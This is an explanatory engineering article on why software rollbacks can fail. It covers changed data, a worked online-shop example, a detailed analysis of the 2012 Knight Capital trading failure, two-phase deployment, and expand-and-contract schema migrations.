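# When software rollback fails: old versions, changed data and commitments that cannot be withdrawn

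## What a rollback restores and what it leaves in place

A rollback replaces a newer version of a program with an earlier one. Operators roll back when a change goes wrong because returning to a version that worked is usually faster than finding the fault. Rollbacks are routine at Google. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes the company's rule that a team that finds or reasonably suspects an error in its release rolls back first and investigates afterwards. But a program that has run for an hour has usually written to databases and sent messages. A rollback replaces the program but leaves these effects in place, and the old version has to work with them.

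### How a new version reaches the machines

Developers keep source code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. To release a version, an automated system builds the source into an artifact (the packaged program that machines can run), tests it, and installs it on the machines that serve users. This last step is called deployment. A large service runs the same program on many machines, and replacing every copy at once would interrupt the service, so operators usually replace a few at a time in a rolling update. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Its manual page *Deployments* describes a rolling update that starts a copy of the new version, removes an old copy, and repeats until no old copies remain. By default, at least 75% of the desired number of copies stay up throughout.

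While this goes on, some machines run the old version and some the new one. During this mixed-version period, both versions may read and write the same database and send each other messages. Many operators prolong it on purpose by first giving the new version a small share of the traffic, a "canary", and comparing its error rate with that of the old version. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. The operators can then pause and roll back before the fault reaches the rest of the users. A canary limits how many requests fail, but it protects data less, since the canary machines often write to the same database as all the others.

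A rollback deploys an old version of a program instead of a new one. Cloudflare runs customers' programs on its own network, and its manual page *Rollbacks* describes the process this way. Cloudflare warns that a rollback does not change databases or other resources connected to the program, and that errors can occur if the structure of the data has changed between the two versions. Cloudflare blocks the rollback if a storage area or message queue that the old version uses no longer exists. Similarly, a Kubernetes rollback restores only the template for each copy of the program, which specifies the software to run.

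Some teams also use feature flags, which are settings that switch a piece of behaviour on or off without a new deployment. Switching a flag off is quicker than a rollback but, like a rollback, it leaves changed data and existing commitments in place.

### Code, persisted state and external commitments

A release can change three things: code, persisted state and external commitments. Code is the program on the machines. Persisted state is data that remains in databases, files or a device's memory after the program that wrote it stops running. External commitments are effects that someone outside the system has received or relied on, such as a trade, a payment or a message.

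Suppose an online shop runs version 1 of its ordering program on ten machines. Version 1 stores each order's total in pounds, so it records a £50 order as 50, and the shop charges the customer's card when the goods ship. Version 2 introduces a £5 loyalty discount, stores totals in pence, and emails each customer a confirmation with the price. By mistake, it also takes the discount off twice. A £50 order that should now cost £45 goes into the database as 4000, and the customer receives an email promising a price of £40. Somebody notices after two hours and 300 orders, and the shop rolls back to version 1.

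The rollback restored only the code layer. All ten machines now run version 1, and new orders are correct, but the 300 records are still as version 2 wrote them. Version 1 reads the number 4000 as pounds, so when the goods ship it will try to charge the customer £4,000. That is £3,955 too much, whereas version 2 would have charged £5 too little, so the rollback made these orders worse. The emails are still in 300 inboxes, and some recipients may have turned down another shop's offer because of them.

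### Rollback, revert, restore, roll forward, compensation

People use these words loosely, often as synonyms for "undo". They name different operations, and each leaves something different in place.

| Term | What someone does | Result in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back into operation after a newer one has run | All machines run version 1; the 300 records and the emails stay |
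| Revert | Makes a new change to the source code that removes an earlier change | The repository no longer contains the discount; the machines go on running version 2 until someone deploys |
| Restore | Replaces current data with a saved copy from an earlier time | The order database returns to its state before the release; all 300 orders disappear from it |
| Roll forward | Repairs the fault by deploying a further new version | Version 3 takes the discount off once and reads pence correctly; the 300 totals stay £5 too low until someone corrects them |
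| Compensation | Takes a new action that offsets an earlier effect without erasing it | The shop honours the £40 price, or sends a correction with a voucher; the first email still exists |

Confusing a rollback with a revert can leave a fault in place. If a developer reverts the change in the repository but deploys nothing, the faulty version keeps running. Rolling back the machines stops the double discount, but it will return in the next release if the operator leaves the repository unchanged.

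Whether rolling back or rolling forward is riskier is disputed. Hilton argues against rolling forward in most cases. A developer who writes a fix while users see errors and managers demand a release time will make mistakes, and at Google hasty fixes have repeatedly failed to cure the original problem or made it worse. Each such fix also moves the service further from a state that anyone has tested. In the shop, though, version 3 is the safer program for the 300 records, since it reads them in the unit in which version 2 wrote them. Preferring rollback therefore means assuming that the old version can handle the data as it now stands. Hilton himself names schema migration, a scripted change to a database's structure that often converts its data too, as the common case in which nobody has checked this. If operators migrate the database and then roll back the program, they are running old code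 on a structure that nobody tested it with. Teams often also write a down migration, a script meant to reverse the schema migration, but it may not restore the data.

A restore is the most drastic of the five operations on the data layer. The shop's saved copy records the data exactly as it was before the release, so restoring it would remove the 300 genuine customer orders that arrived afterward. A checkpoint, a saved copy of chosen files or state to which a tool can return, works the same way on a smaller scale. Returning to it brings back what somebody chose to save and may overwrite later work.

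### When the earlier state can come back exactly

The affected state returns to exactly what it was only if three conditions hold. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets them out for the actions of AI agents, but they apply to any change.

The first is a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the change. A log entry showing that order 1187 changed at 14:05 does not help if it omits the old value. Suppose version 2 had also converted all the shop's older orders from pounds to pence. Dividing by 100 would restore the old numbers, since the conversion lost nothing. If version 2 had instead rounded every total to the nearest pound, no script could recover the missing pence, and the shop would need a copy from before the change.

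The person undoing the change must also have the authority and the means to write the earlier state back without anyone else's help. The shop's operators can write to the shop's own database, but not to a customer's bank account or the courier's delivery schedule. This condition can easily fail within one company too. If only one administrator can restore the database, and she is asleep or on a flight, nobody can restore it for the next several hours.

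Finally, a rollback can restore everything only if no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The shop cannot meet this condition, because even if its engineers correct all 300 records, the customers will still have read that the price was £40. The shop can only compensate for that layer, at a cost that depends partly on the customers.

### When the old code can safely run again

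A rollback without a data restore works only if the old version can correctly handle everything the new version has written and everything other systems now send it. Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at Amazon, reports that the most common obstacle to rollback there is a change of protocol, the agreed format in which programs store or exchange data. For example, if a new version starts compressing data before writing it to disk, the old version cannot read that data after a rollback.

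In Pokkunuri's other example, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and each closes the connection if the other's signal is late. A developer changes the interval to ten seconds. While both versions are in use, during the deployment and again during the rollback, servers with the old version disconnect healthy servers with the new one. If the other server belongs to a different team that keeps the new version, the fault continues after the rollback. Only one number has changed, and Pokkunuri acknowledges that such changes are hard to catch by reading code or design documents. Amazon therefore tests both the upgrade and the rollback for each deployment.

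The word "correctly" in the condition matters because the dangerous case is often a program that misreads data without reporting an error, as version 1 does with the 4000. Han, P C and colleagues (2026), in *UpFuzz*, describe a real fault of this kind in Cassandra, a widely used distributed database. After an upgrade from version 2.2 to 3.0, a query for one row of a table could return two. This happened only if the row ended at the boundary of one of the blocks into which Cassandra divides a table and someone had earlier deleted the table's last column. They also tested current stable versions of Cassandra and two other storage systems and found 15 previously unreported incompatibilities between versions, four of which lose or corrupt data.

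*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 failures that occurred during upgrades of eight widely used systems. About two thirds came from an incompatibility between the old and new versions; of these, 60% arose through stored data and 40% through network messages. The figures cover upgrades, in which new code must handle old data, whereas in a rollback old code must handle data written by the new version. This is arguably harder, since the developers of a new version can study the old format, while those who wrote the old version could not foresee the new one. The study also cannot show how often rollbacks work, because it drew on public bug reports, and operators who fixed a failure by rolling back may never have filed one.

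The usual precaution is two-phase deployment, in which engineers first enable every machine to read a new format and only later let any machine write it. Without this precaution, a release can very early reach its point of no return, after which the planned rollback no longer restores a working earlier state. In the shop, this happened when version 2 stored its first order in pence, perhaps seconds after the first of the ten machines started running it, and two hours before anyone saw a problem.

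### Why people lean on rollback when AI writes the code

Approval of a software change has traditionally relied on someone reading it, but that is less and less safe to assume. In "vibe coding", a person describes the desired program in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (2025) reports that the developer often accepts the output with little or no adjustment. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blogs, forum posts and similar material, found that people knowingly accepted flawed code for speed and reported confusion when they tried to understand it. Some had no coding background. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 people, participants said that explanations of what such code does and why would help make it easier to trust.

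Someone who cannot judge a change by reading it needs another reason to approve it, such as the ability to undo it. Engineers have begun to make this argument openly. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen credit careful human inspection with maintaining code quality at their company, CloudKitchens. They expect companies to want a lighter process as AI writes more of the code, and they propose canary releases with rollback. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, recommends the tool's checkpoints to users who want to try variations and still have a working state to return to.

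Usage data partly supports this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, so they are still monitoring it. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude judged that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure can understate the risk of approving a release, because Claude rated each action in isolation. An agent that adds an email function to the shop's program has only edited a file, which anyone can undo, but the emails the deployed program later sends cannot be unsent.

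None of this measures how often the prospect of an easy undo leads someone to approve a change they have not understood. A reasonable guess is that this happens fairly often, and the rollback they expect can fail in many ways. The old version may be unsafe to run under present conditions, as the trading firm Knight Capital discovered in 2012. A schema migration may have left it with data it cannot use, or the faulty version may have damaged records that have no clean copy. Some devices block older firmware (the software built into them) with an anti-rollback counter, a hardware number that can only increase. Banks, customers and trading partners may have already acted on what they received. An agent may have changed live systems that its checkpoints do not cover, and reverting AI-written code can break work that other developers have built on it. The rollback procedure may also be sound on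 paper but never tried until an outage.

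## Confirming that the old version is safe to run: Knight Capital in 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault in the order-routing software of Knight Capital, a US trading firm, set off millions of unwanted share trades that eventually cost the firm over $460 million. While the trades were going out, Knight's staff removed newly installed code from seven servers where it was working correctly. This made matters worse, because the older code had run for years but could not safely handle the orders now arriving. Only its inputs were different, and nobody has reported that changed or damaged data played any part.

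The best evidence is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, as the SEC (2013) announced the same day. No court tested those findings, but the investigators had Knight's cooperation and more than a year to work, while newspapers in the first week after the failure relied heavily on anonymous sources.

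### An unused function and a reused flag

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its main systems, a router named SMARS, received "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm, such as a customer's order to buy 500 shares, and divided them into smaller "child" orders that it sent to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors, on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could take part. The SEC had approved the scheme only on 3 July.

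The new code was to replace a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. An order could still start Power Peg if it carried a particular flag, a yes-or-no marker, set to "yes". Knight reused this flag in the new code to mark orders that belonged to the Retail Liquidity Program, but in the old code "yes" still started Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg in the same release, which would have left the flag with only one meaning.

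By then Power Peg was also broken. When Knight still used it, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and the router stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter earlier in the router's code because another application needed it, which disconnected it from Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and since no orders used it, the defect went unnoticed for seven years.

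### One server out of eight

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review, so nobody realised that the eighth server still had Power Peg and lacked the new code.

Knight probably had little chance to catch the mistake during the staged deployment, because the exchange had not yet opened the scheme and the SEC mentions no flagged orders before 1 August. Without such orders, the one old server and the seven new ones would have behaved alike.

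The first visible sign came at about 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began sending automatic emails in response to eligible orders that some customers had sent for trading before the official opening. The emails referred to the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight employees had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who read the first ones and remembered that the firm had retired Power Peg nine years earlier would have had almost an hour and a half to find out why its name was appearing again.

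### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

Once the market opened, the seven updated servers processed their orders correctly. On the eighth, events took a different course:

1. A customer's order for, say, 500 shares reached the server with the flag set to "yes".
2. The old code started Power Peg, which sent a child order for some of the shares to an exchange or another trading venue.
3. The venue carried out the trade and reported it to Knight.
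4. Because Power Peg no longer had a working counter, the router sent another child order, and then another, even after the customer's 500 shares were complete.
5. A different part of Knight's order-handling system registered that the parent order was complete, but it had no means of telling the router, which went on sending.

The SEC counted 212 customer orders (parent orders) that went through Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, they led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 trades per order and almost 1,500 per second, averaging about 100 shares each.

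The surplus shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million position limit. But the limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

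By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy. Together these positions were more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

### Why removing the new code made things worse

The exchange's chief executive said that it noticed the problem and contacted Knight within minutes (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012, *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*). Yet Knight, which had no procedures for such an incident, took more than half an hour to stop the program. Its technology staff searched for the cause while the router was still connected to the market, and in one attempt to stop the trades they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it.

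The new code was not at fault, but suspecting it was reasonable because the trouble had started as soon as it went into use. Engineers following Google's roll-back-first rule would also have rolled back. Customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so Power Peg now started on the seven servers too.

| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
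| New code | Ordinary routing | Retail Liquidity Program, handled correctly |
| Old code | Ordinary routing | Power Peg, with no limit on child orders |

(The SEC describes only the flagged orders. The entries for orders without the flag are an inference from the router's normal operation before 1 August.)

The old code was harmless on 31 July because orders did not carry the flag. It became dangerous the next day, when they did. Uninstalling the new version returned seven servers to the old code (the bottom row of the table), but incoming orders still carried the flag (the right-hand column). To restore the conditions of 31 July, Knight would also have had to remove the flag from incoming orders or keep flagged orders away from the router.

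The public record does not contain enough information to calculate how much the rollback added to the loss. The SEC does not state when Knight uninstalled the code or how many trades followed. It also says the 212 orders arrived before the market opened, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that further incoming orders started Power Peg after the uninstall. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report an analysis of trading volume across the whole exchange. In the third minute, volume was 116% above the previous week's average. The excess peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater than usual. Power Peg spreading from one server to eight would produce a climb like this, but so might orders steadily building up on the eighth server alone. Neither the newspaper nor the SEC links the peak to the rollback.

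Another, smaller gap is that the SEC does not explain how Power Peg got onto the seven servers, where it "was present" after the uninstall. Elsewhere the order implies that the deployment had removed it from those servers. If so, the uninstall put it back, as expected when a rollback undoes a release that deleted code.

### What became of the trades

Knight still held the positions after it stopped the router. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported that day, in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*, that the exchange had cancelled trades in only six stocks, those whose prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price, and had announced that all other trades would stand. The Trade lists the six: Wizzard Software, China Cord Blood, Reaves Utility Income Fund, E-House, American Reprographics and Quicksilver Resources. The cancellations covered trades between 9:30 and 10:15.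 Wizzard had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14.

Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, wanted more trades cancelled. According to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*, he telephoned Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, that same afternoon and raised the rules on erroneous trades, but she gave no view during the call. The SEC later refused an exemption. The Lincoln Daily News (2012) places Knight's request on the following weekend, after the firm had announced that the positions were gone, so the sequence is uncertain. In Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, she argued that Knight should bear the cost of its own technology mistakes and that there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses". Other traders had received better or worse prices because of Knight's orders, and cancelling more trades would have disrupted what they had since done in reliance on those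 trades.

So Knight had to close its positions by trading. Its traders began that day and cut the total from nearly $7 billion to $4.6 billion by the close, according to newspaper reports cited by Albinus in *Knight Capital's Surprise $7 Billion Bounty*. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. Palisades Hudson, a financial adviser, says Goldman took the entire unwanted position, which is compatible with the other reports only if it means the position that remained after the first day's selling. On 2 August Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had closed out everything, at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million.

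The reported loss later rose. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* for 2012 puts it at $457.6 million, and *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports $461.1 million from the firm's quarterly results. Knight's share price fell by three quarters in two days (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*), and some large customers stopped sending it orders. The firm survived by selling investors a 73% stake for $400 million.

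### Details that the SEC's findings do not support

According to the SEC, Knight's new code handled its orders correctly, and the runaway function was at least nine years old. Some accounts still in circulation contradict this and lead to the wrong lesson about rollback. Albinus, for example, blames a "brand new trading algorithm" that was allegedly untested. If that were right, removing the algorithm would have fixed the problem.

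Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software* correctly reported old software as the cause within days. Its two anonymous sources also said that the system multiplied trades by 1,000, and that Knight's staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the problem. The SEC describes no multiplier, and Power Peg had no stopping point. The SEC doesn't mention the search either, and the sources may have confused the eight servers with eight sets of software.

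Palisades Hudson and Albinus both describe a buying spree of about $7 billion, though nearly half of the position was shares that Knight had sold. The Register (2012) attributes the loss to a program that repeatedly bought at the higher asking price and instantly sold at the lower bid price. A program that mainly did this would have finished with few shares, not with positions of $6.65 billion. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) says that Knight's own buying pushed prices up and that the firm then had to sell at lower prices, an explanation that fits the SEC's figures better. The SEC found that in 37 stocks Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

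Even the SEC's press release mistakenly reports that the router sent more than 4 million orders. The settlement reports over 4 million completed trades and gives the number of orders only as "millions".

### Which precautions would have helped

The SEC names a few measures that could have prevented or limited the loss. Only some of them would also have made the rollback safe, a distinction the SEC does not consider.

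| Precaution | Would it have prevented the fault on the eighth server? | Would it have made the rollback safe? |
|---|---|---|
| A second person checks all eight servers before 1 August | Yes | No |
| Knight gives the new scheme a flag of its own | Yes, almost certainly | Yes, almost certainly |
| Knight deletes Power Peg in an earlier, separate release | Yes | Yes |
| Knight retests Power Peg in 2005 and repairs the counter | No, but the surplus trades would not have followed | Largely |
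| Knight takes the flag off incoming orders before it uninstalls anything | No | Yes |
| Knight disconnects the router before it attempts repairs | No, but it would have cut the trading short | Only while the router stayed disconnected |

The second check takes the least work and is the one commentators mention most often. If the new code had been on all eight servers, 1 August would probably have been an ordinary day, but the old version would have been as dangerous as before. If Knight had found an unrelated error in the new code a week later and rolled back all eight servers while flagged orders were arriving, Power Peg would have started on every one. A complete deployment can therefore hide the fact that rolling back is unsafe.

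A separate flag would have removed the conflict. The old code on the eighth server would have had no instruction for it, so the server would probably have ignored the flag and routed the orders normally, or else rejected them. Some customers might have missed a better price. The SEC does not explain why Knight reused the old flag. There may have been a practical reason, such as a fixed message format with no room for another field, in which case Knight could have deleted the old function first.

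Knight planned to delete Power Peg in the same release that gave its flag a new meaning, so undoing the release also meant undoing the deletion. If Knight had removed Power Peg earlier, say in June, and run the router without it for a few weeks, a rollback in August would have returned to the June version, in which the flag could not start anything. The server that the technician missed in August would also have been harmless, unless the technician had missed it in June too.

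The missing 2005 retest is harder to judge. A working counter would have stopped each parent order at the right number of shares, limiting the fault to a few hundred misrouted orders. Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, considers the missing retest the firm's biggest failure, ahead of leaving the dead code in place in 2003, and calls the unchecked deployment perhaps the least egregious. This is defensible as a ranking of carelessness, but it omits the reuse of the flag. Power Peg had been on the servers, broken and untested, for seven years without costing Knight anything, and it became dangerous when the firm reused the flag and started sending it orders again.

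Removing the flag from incoming orders would have kept new parent orders from starting Power Peg on seven of the servers, though it might not have stopped those already running on the eighth. It would not have prevented the original fault. The SEC does not state which system set the flag. Knight could have switched it off at the source if one of its own systems set it, but would have needed to filter customers' orders as they came in if customers set it.

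Disconnecting the router would have made the diagnosis less urgent. If the trades had been spread evenly over the 45 minutes, disconnecting it after five minutes would have prevented eight ninths of them, and the true share was probably higher because the volume was climbing. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. But if the staff had rolled back while the router was disconnected and then reconnected it, flagged orders would have started Power Peg again.

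An automatic limit would have helped whichever version was running. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Varma objects that a component that receives instructions only from components that have already been checked should not have to repeat their checks, just as a program does not ask for the user's password at every step. That is fair for inputs, but the 212 customer orders were valid when they entered the router and the fault arose inside it, so only a check on the router's output could have caught it.

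### What to check before relying on the old version

Knight's staff could truthfully have said on 1 August that the old version had worked the day before. Release approvers often hear the same assurance about a rollback. It is weak evidence that the rollback is safe unless the inputs are also unchanged, which an approver can check without reading the whole change.

A team can list every flag, message field and setting that the release introduces or gives a new meaning, then search the old version's code for each name. If a name does not appear there, the old version will usually ignore or reject it, and a developer should confirm which. If it appears with a different meaning, as the Power Peg flag did, the rollback is unsafe until someone changes the name or removes the old function. The search should include code the team believes is dead, because nobody will otherwise look there.

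If the release both deletes an old function and reuses its flag, the approver should ask for two releases. The first deletes the function and runs long enough to show that nothing depended on it. The second gives the flag its new meaning, and the team keeps the first as the rollback version. The team must also discard or block any earlier version, because an operator in a hurry may otherwise roll back to one that still contains the old function.

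A test should confirm that the old version is safe to run. It should use the exact version that operators would return to, a simulated exchange, and the kind of orders that will arrive after the release. A single order with the new flag would probably have exposed Power Peg within seconds, because child orders would have kept appearing after the parent order was complete. Amazon's practice of testing both upgrade and rollback would catch such a fault only if the test traffic included the new flag, which traffic from before the release would not.

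The approver also needs evidence of what is installed on each server. A deployment log may record only what the technician meant to install, so it is safer to compute a fingerprint of the installed files on every server and compare them. The same comparison is useful during an incident, before anyone rolls back. At Knight, it would have shown that one of the eight servers differed from the rest and was running the old code, giving staff good reason to take that server out of service and leave the other seven alone.

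Finally, the rollback plan has to cover the systems that send the inputs and specify the sequence of steps. During a release, the new code should reach every machine before any order carries the new flag. During a rollback, operators should first stop new orders from carrying the flag, then cancel the orders already in progress or wait for them to finish, and only then restore the old code. The plan should name the person who can switch the flag off and state how long this takes. If the flag comes from another company that cannot withdraw it quickly, the team needs its own filter in place before the release.

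## Changing stored data so that the old version can still use it

Stored data can make old code unsafe to run, as incoming orders did at Knight. A team can prepare for this, but it must do so before the new version writes any data, and it usually has to spread one change over several releases.

### Reading a new format before writing it

Suppose a service stores its records as XML, a text format that labels each value with tags, and its developers want to move to JSON, a more compact text format. If they made the whole change in one release, the first updated machine would start writing JSON that the other machines could not read. Errors would begin during the deployment and continue after a rollback, because the JSON records would still be there. Amazon uses two-phase deployment for such a change, with a release named Prepare followed by one named Activate.

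| Version | Reads | Writes | Safe to roll back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (original) | XML | XML | |
| V2 (Prepare) | XML and JSON | XML | V1, while no JSON exists |
| V3 (Activate) | XML and JSON | JSON | V2 only |

If V3 turns out to be faulty, operators can return to V2, which reads both the older XML and the JSON records that V3 wrote. They cannot then return to V1, because it cannot read the JSON. Rolling back from V2 to V1 was safe when V2 was released, but it stopped being safe when V3 wrote its first record, even though V2 itself had not changed. An approver who sees a tested rollback for each release could easily assume that operators can roll back from V3 all the way to V1.

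The wait between the two releases gives faults in V2 time to appear while V1 is still available. Amazon calls it the bake period and usually allows a few days. A few days will not cover a monthly job, such as sending invoices, so a team with such jobs has reason to wait longer.

Amazon's engineers also check every server at the end of Prepare. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of machines is healthy, but a machine that missed V2 will fail to read data as soon as V3 starts writing. Knight's deployment reached seven of eight servers, which would have passed a threshold of 80%. When Pokkunuri coordinated a change to the format of messages between the servers of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, he confirmed that each phase had succeeded on every server before going on.

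The program must be able to read XML long after Activate, because the older records are still in XML. Developers can remove the code that reads XML only after a script has rewritten all of those records in JSON, which Amazon calls backfilling.

The same sequence makes Pokkunuri's two other examples safe. For compressed data, the first release can decompress records but does not yet compress any. For the signal between servers, the first release makes every server wait ten seconds for a signal before closing a connection, while still sending its own every five seconds. The second release lengthens the interval between signals. When one program writes data and another reads it, Amazon updates the readers before the writers and rolls them back in the reverse order.

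Even a release that only adds a field can lose data, because many programs read a whole record, change one value and write the whole record back. Microsoft warns users of Service Fabric, its system for running programs across many machines, that an old version may discard a new field when it reads a record, so that the value is lost. For example, if a new version of a shop's program adds a delivery note to each order, and a machine with the old version then corrects the address, the note disappears and is still missing after every machine has the new version.

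Where possible, Amazon designs its formats so that an old version keeps the fields it cannot interpret and writes them back unchanged. Amazon can then add a field without the two phases. This does not help when an existing field changes meaning, as the order total did when the shop switched from pounds to pence.

### Why a down migration can run without error and still fail

When a schema migration and the down migration meant to reverse it both run without an error, this shows only that the database accepted the result, not that the change is reversible.

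Suppose a company has a table of customer accounts whose `status` column marks 300 accounts as "suspended" and 700 as "closed". Suspended customers can restore their accounts by paying an overdue bill, while a nightly job deletes a closed customer's files after 90 days. Version 2 of the program treats both groups alike, so its schema migration changes the status of all 1,000 accounts to "inactive".

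The down migration has to replace "inactive" with something that version 1 accepts, and nothing in the column tells it which word belongs where. The developer has a few options, all of them bad:

| What the down migration writes | Accounts right | Accounts wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Closed" for all | 700 | 300 | The nightly job deletes files that suspended customers may come back for |
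| "Suspended" for all | 300 | 700 | The company keeps files it meant to delete, and former customers can reopen their accounts |
| "Suspended" for 300 at random, "closed" for the rest | About 580 | About 420 | Both kinds of error, but the totals look right |

In the random version, about 90 of the 300 accounts marked "suspended" really were suspended, and about 490 of the 700 marked "closed" really were closed. That makes about 580 correct, fewer than the 700 that would be correct if every account were marked "closed". But the random version restores the original totals of 300 and 700, so it would pass a check that only counted the accounts under each status.

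Operators could also roll back the program and leave the data unchanged. Version 1 would then read a status it has no rule for. It might stop with an error, which somebody would at least notice. But if its code blocks only accounts marked "suspended" or "closed", it would let all 1,000 customers in.

Testing the down migration on an empty database reveals none of this. Prisma, which makes database tools, offers developers a separate database for each set of changes, where they can rehearse a migration. Prisma does not copy production data into these databases, which is sensible for privacy, but unless someone adds realistic rows, the rehearsal tests only the structure and not the data conversion.

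The lost information, whether each of 1,000 accounts was suspended or closed, would fit into 125 bytes. If the migration had first copied every account number and its old status into a separate table, the down migration could have looked up the old statuses there.

A rollback across a schema migration works only if two conditions hold. The migration must have converted existing rows without losing information, or a copy of their old values must still exist. Rows that the new version has written since must also have a valid form in the old schema.

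A conversion loses nothing if it never turns two different old values into the same new value. Converting pounds to pence is therefore safe, but merging two statuses loses the distinction between them. Prisma's *Using the expand and contract pattern for schema changes* gives the example of splitting a single name column into first and last names. A script will probably split "John Smith" correctly, but it may go wrong with "Juan Carlos Ferdinand Garcia". Wherever the script splits the name, the down migration can recover the original by joining the two parts. But if the team later repeats the upgrade, the script splits the names again, possibly wrongly, and any corrections that people made by hand after the first upgrade are lost.

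The condition for newer rows is easier to forget, and keeping a copy of the old data does not satisfy it. Suppose the company copied the 1,000 old statuses and rolls back a week later. By then, 25 of those customers have become active again, and version 2 has made 40 other accounts inactive. The copy has the correct status for the 975 accounts that stayed inactive, but the down migration must not apply it to the 25, or it would lock out customers who have just returned. The correct status for the other 40 is unknown because version 2 did not record why an account became inactive. Staff would have to look into each one or choose the status that does less harm when it is wrong, which here is "suspended", since nothing deletes a suspended customer's files.

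Real migrations run into the same problem. Willison (2023) points to one at the payments company Stripe, which moved from a single subscription per customer to several. Once a customer has a second subscription, the old structure cannot store it. MongoDB, a widely used database that stores records as documents, introduced new settings for collections of time-stamped data in version 7.0. MongoDB instructs operators who want to go back to 6.0 to first change collections that use these settings to an older setting where possible, and to delete the rest.

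### Expand-and-contract

Teams can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the old column and adding the new one beside it. In *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)*, Santos traces the idea to Joshua Kerievsky and a 2010 talk. In this method, now usually called expand-and-contract, the database first expands to hold both forms of the data, then contracts to the new form once no program needs the old one.

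For the accounts, the team adds a column named `state`, which will contain "active" or "inactive", and for the time being it keeps `status`, with "active", "suspended" and "closed". What was one release becomes six steps. (Versions 2 to 4 below replace the single version 2 that overwrote `status`.)

| Step | Situation afterwards | What the team can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new column | `state` exists but is empty; version 1 keeps running | Everything |
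| 2. Write both | Version 2 writes both columns and reads `status` | Everything; version 1 finds `status` complete |
| 3. Copy old rows | A script has filled in `state` for the older accounts, 1,000 of them as "inactive" | Everything; the script did not change `status` |
| 4. Switch reads | Version 3 reads `state` and still writes both | The program can go back to version 2 or 1, but `status` cannot hold any information that exists only in the new form |
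| 5. Stop old writes | Version 4 reads and writes only `state` | The program can go back to version 3, but no longer to 2 or 1 |
| 6. Drop the old column | `status` no longer exists | Version 3 fails too, because it writes to a missing column; only a kept copy or backup tells suspended from closed |

The new column in step 1 has to allow empty entries or provide a default, because version 1 is still adding accounts and supplies no value for `state`. Otherwise, adding the column causes an outage in which the database rejects every new account.

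Step 2 involves a decision that a reader of the code could overlook. Writing both columns keeps the old version usable only if the values in `status` are correct, so version 2 must still find out whether each account is suspended or closed. If the change was meant to remove that question, the team must either keep asking it until step 5 or write a default value and accept that a rollback will treat some customers wrongly.

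Prisma allows teams to swap steps 2 and 3. But if the team copies first, any account that changes between the copy and the start of double writing will have an outdated `state`, and the team has to copy again to correct it. Rolling back from version 2 to version 1 causes a similar problem, because version 1 changes `status` and ignores `state`. The team has to repeat the copy before trying version 2 again.

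In an example from Prisma, rolling back can lose data before the program starts reading from the new table, although Prisma says that switch may be the first point at which this happens. A parks department moves the locations of its play equipment into a new table, and the copying script adds the size of each playground from an outside source. The old table has no place for sizes, and Prisma warns that a team that rolls back after the copy would lose them. However, the team would lose them only if it also deleted the new table, so an operator in a hurry should roll back the program and leave the new table in place.

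The team in that example controls reads and writes with two feature flags, so it can quickly switch reads back to the old table at step 4. Problems with the new structure tend to first appear at that step, under full load.

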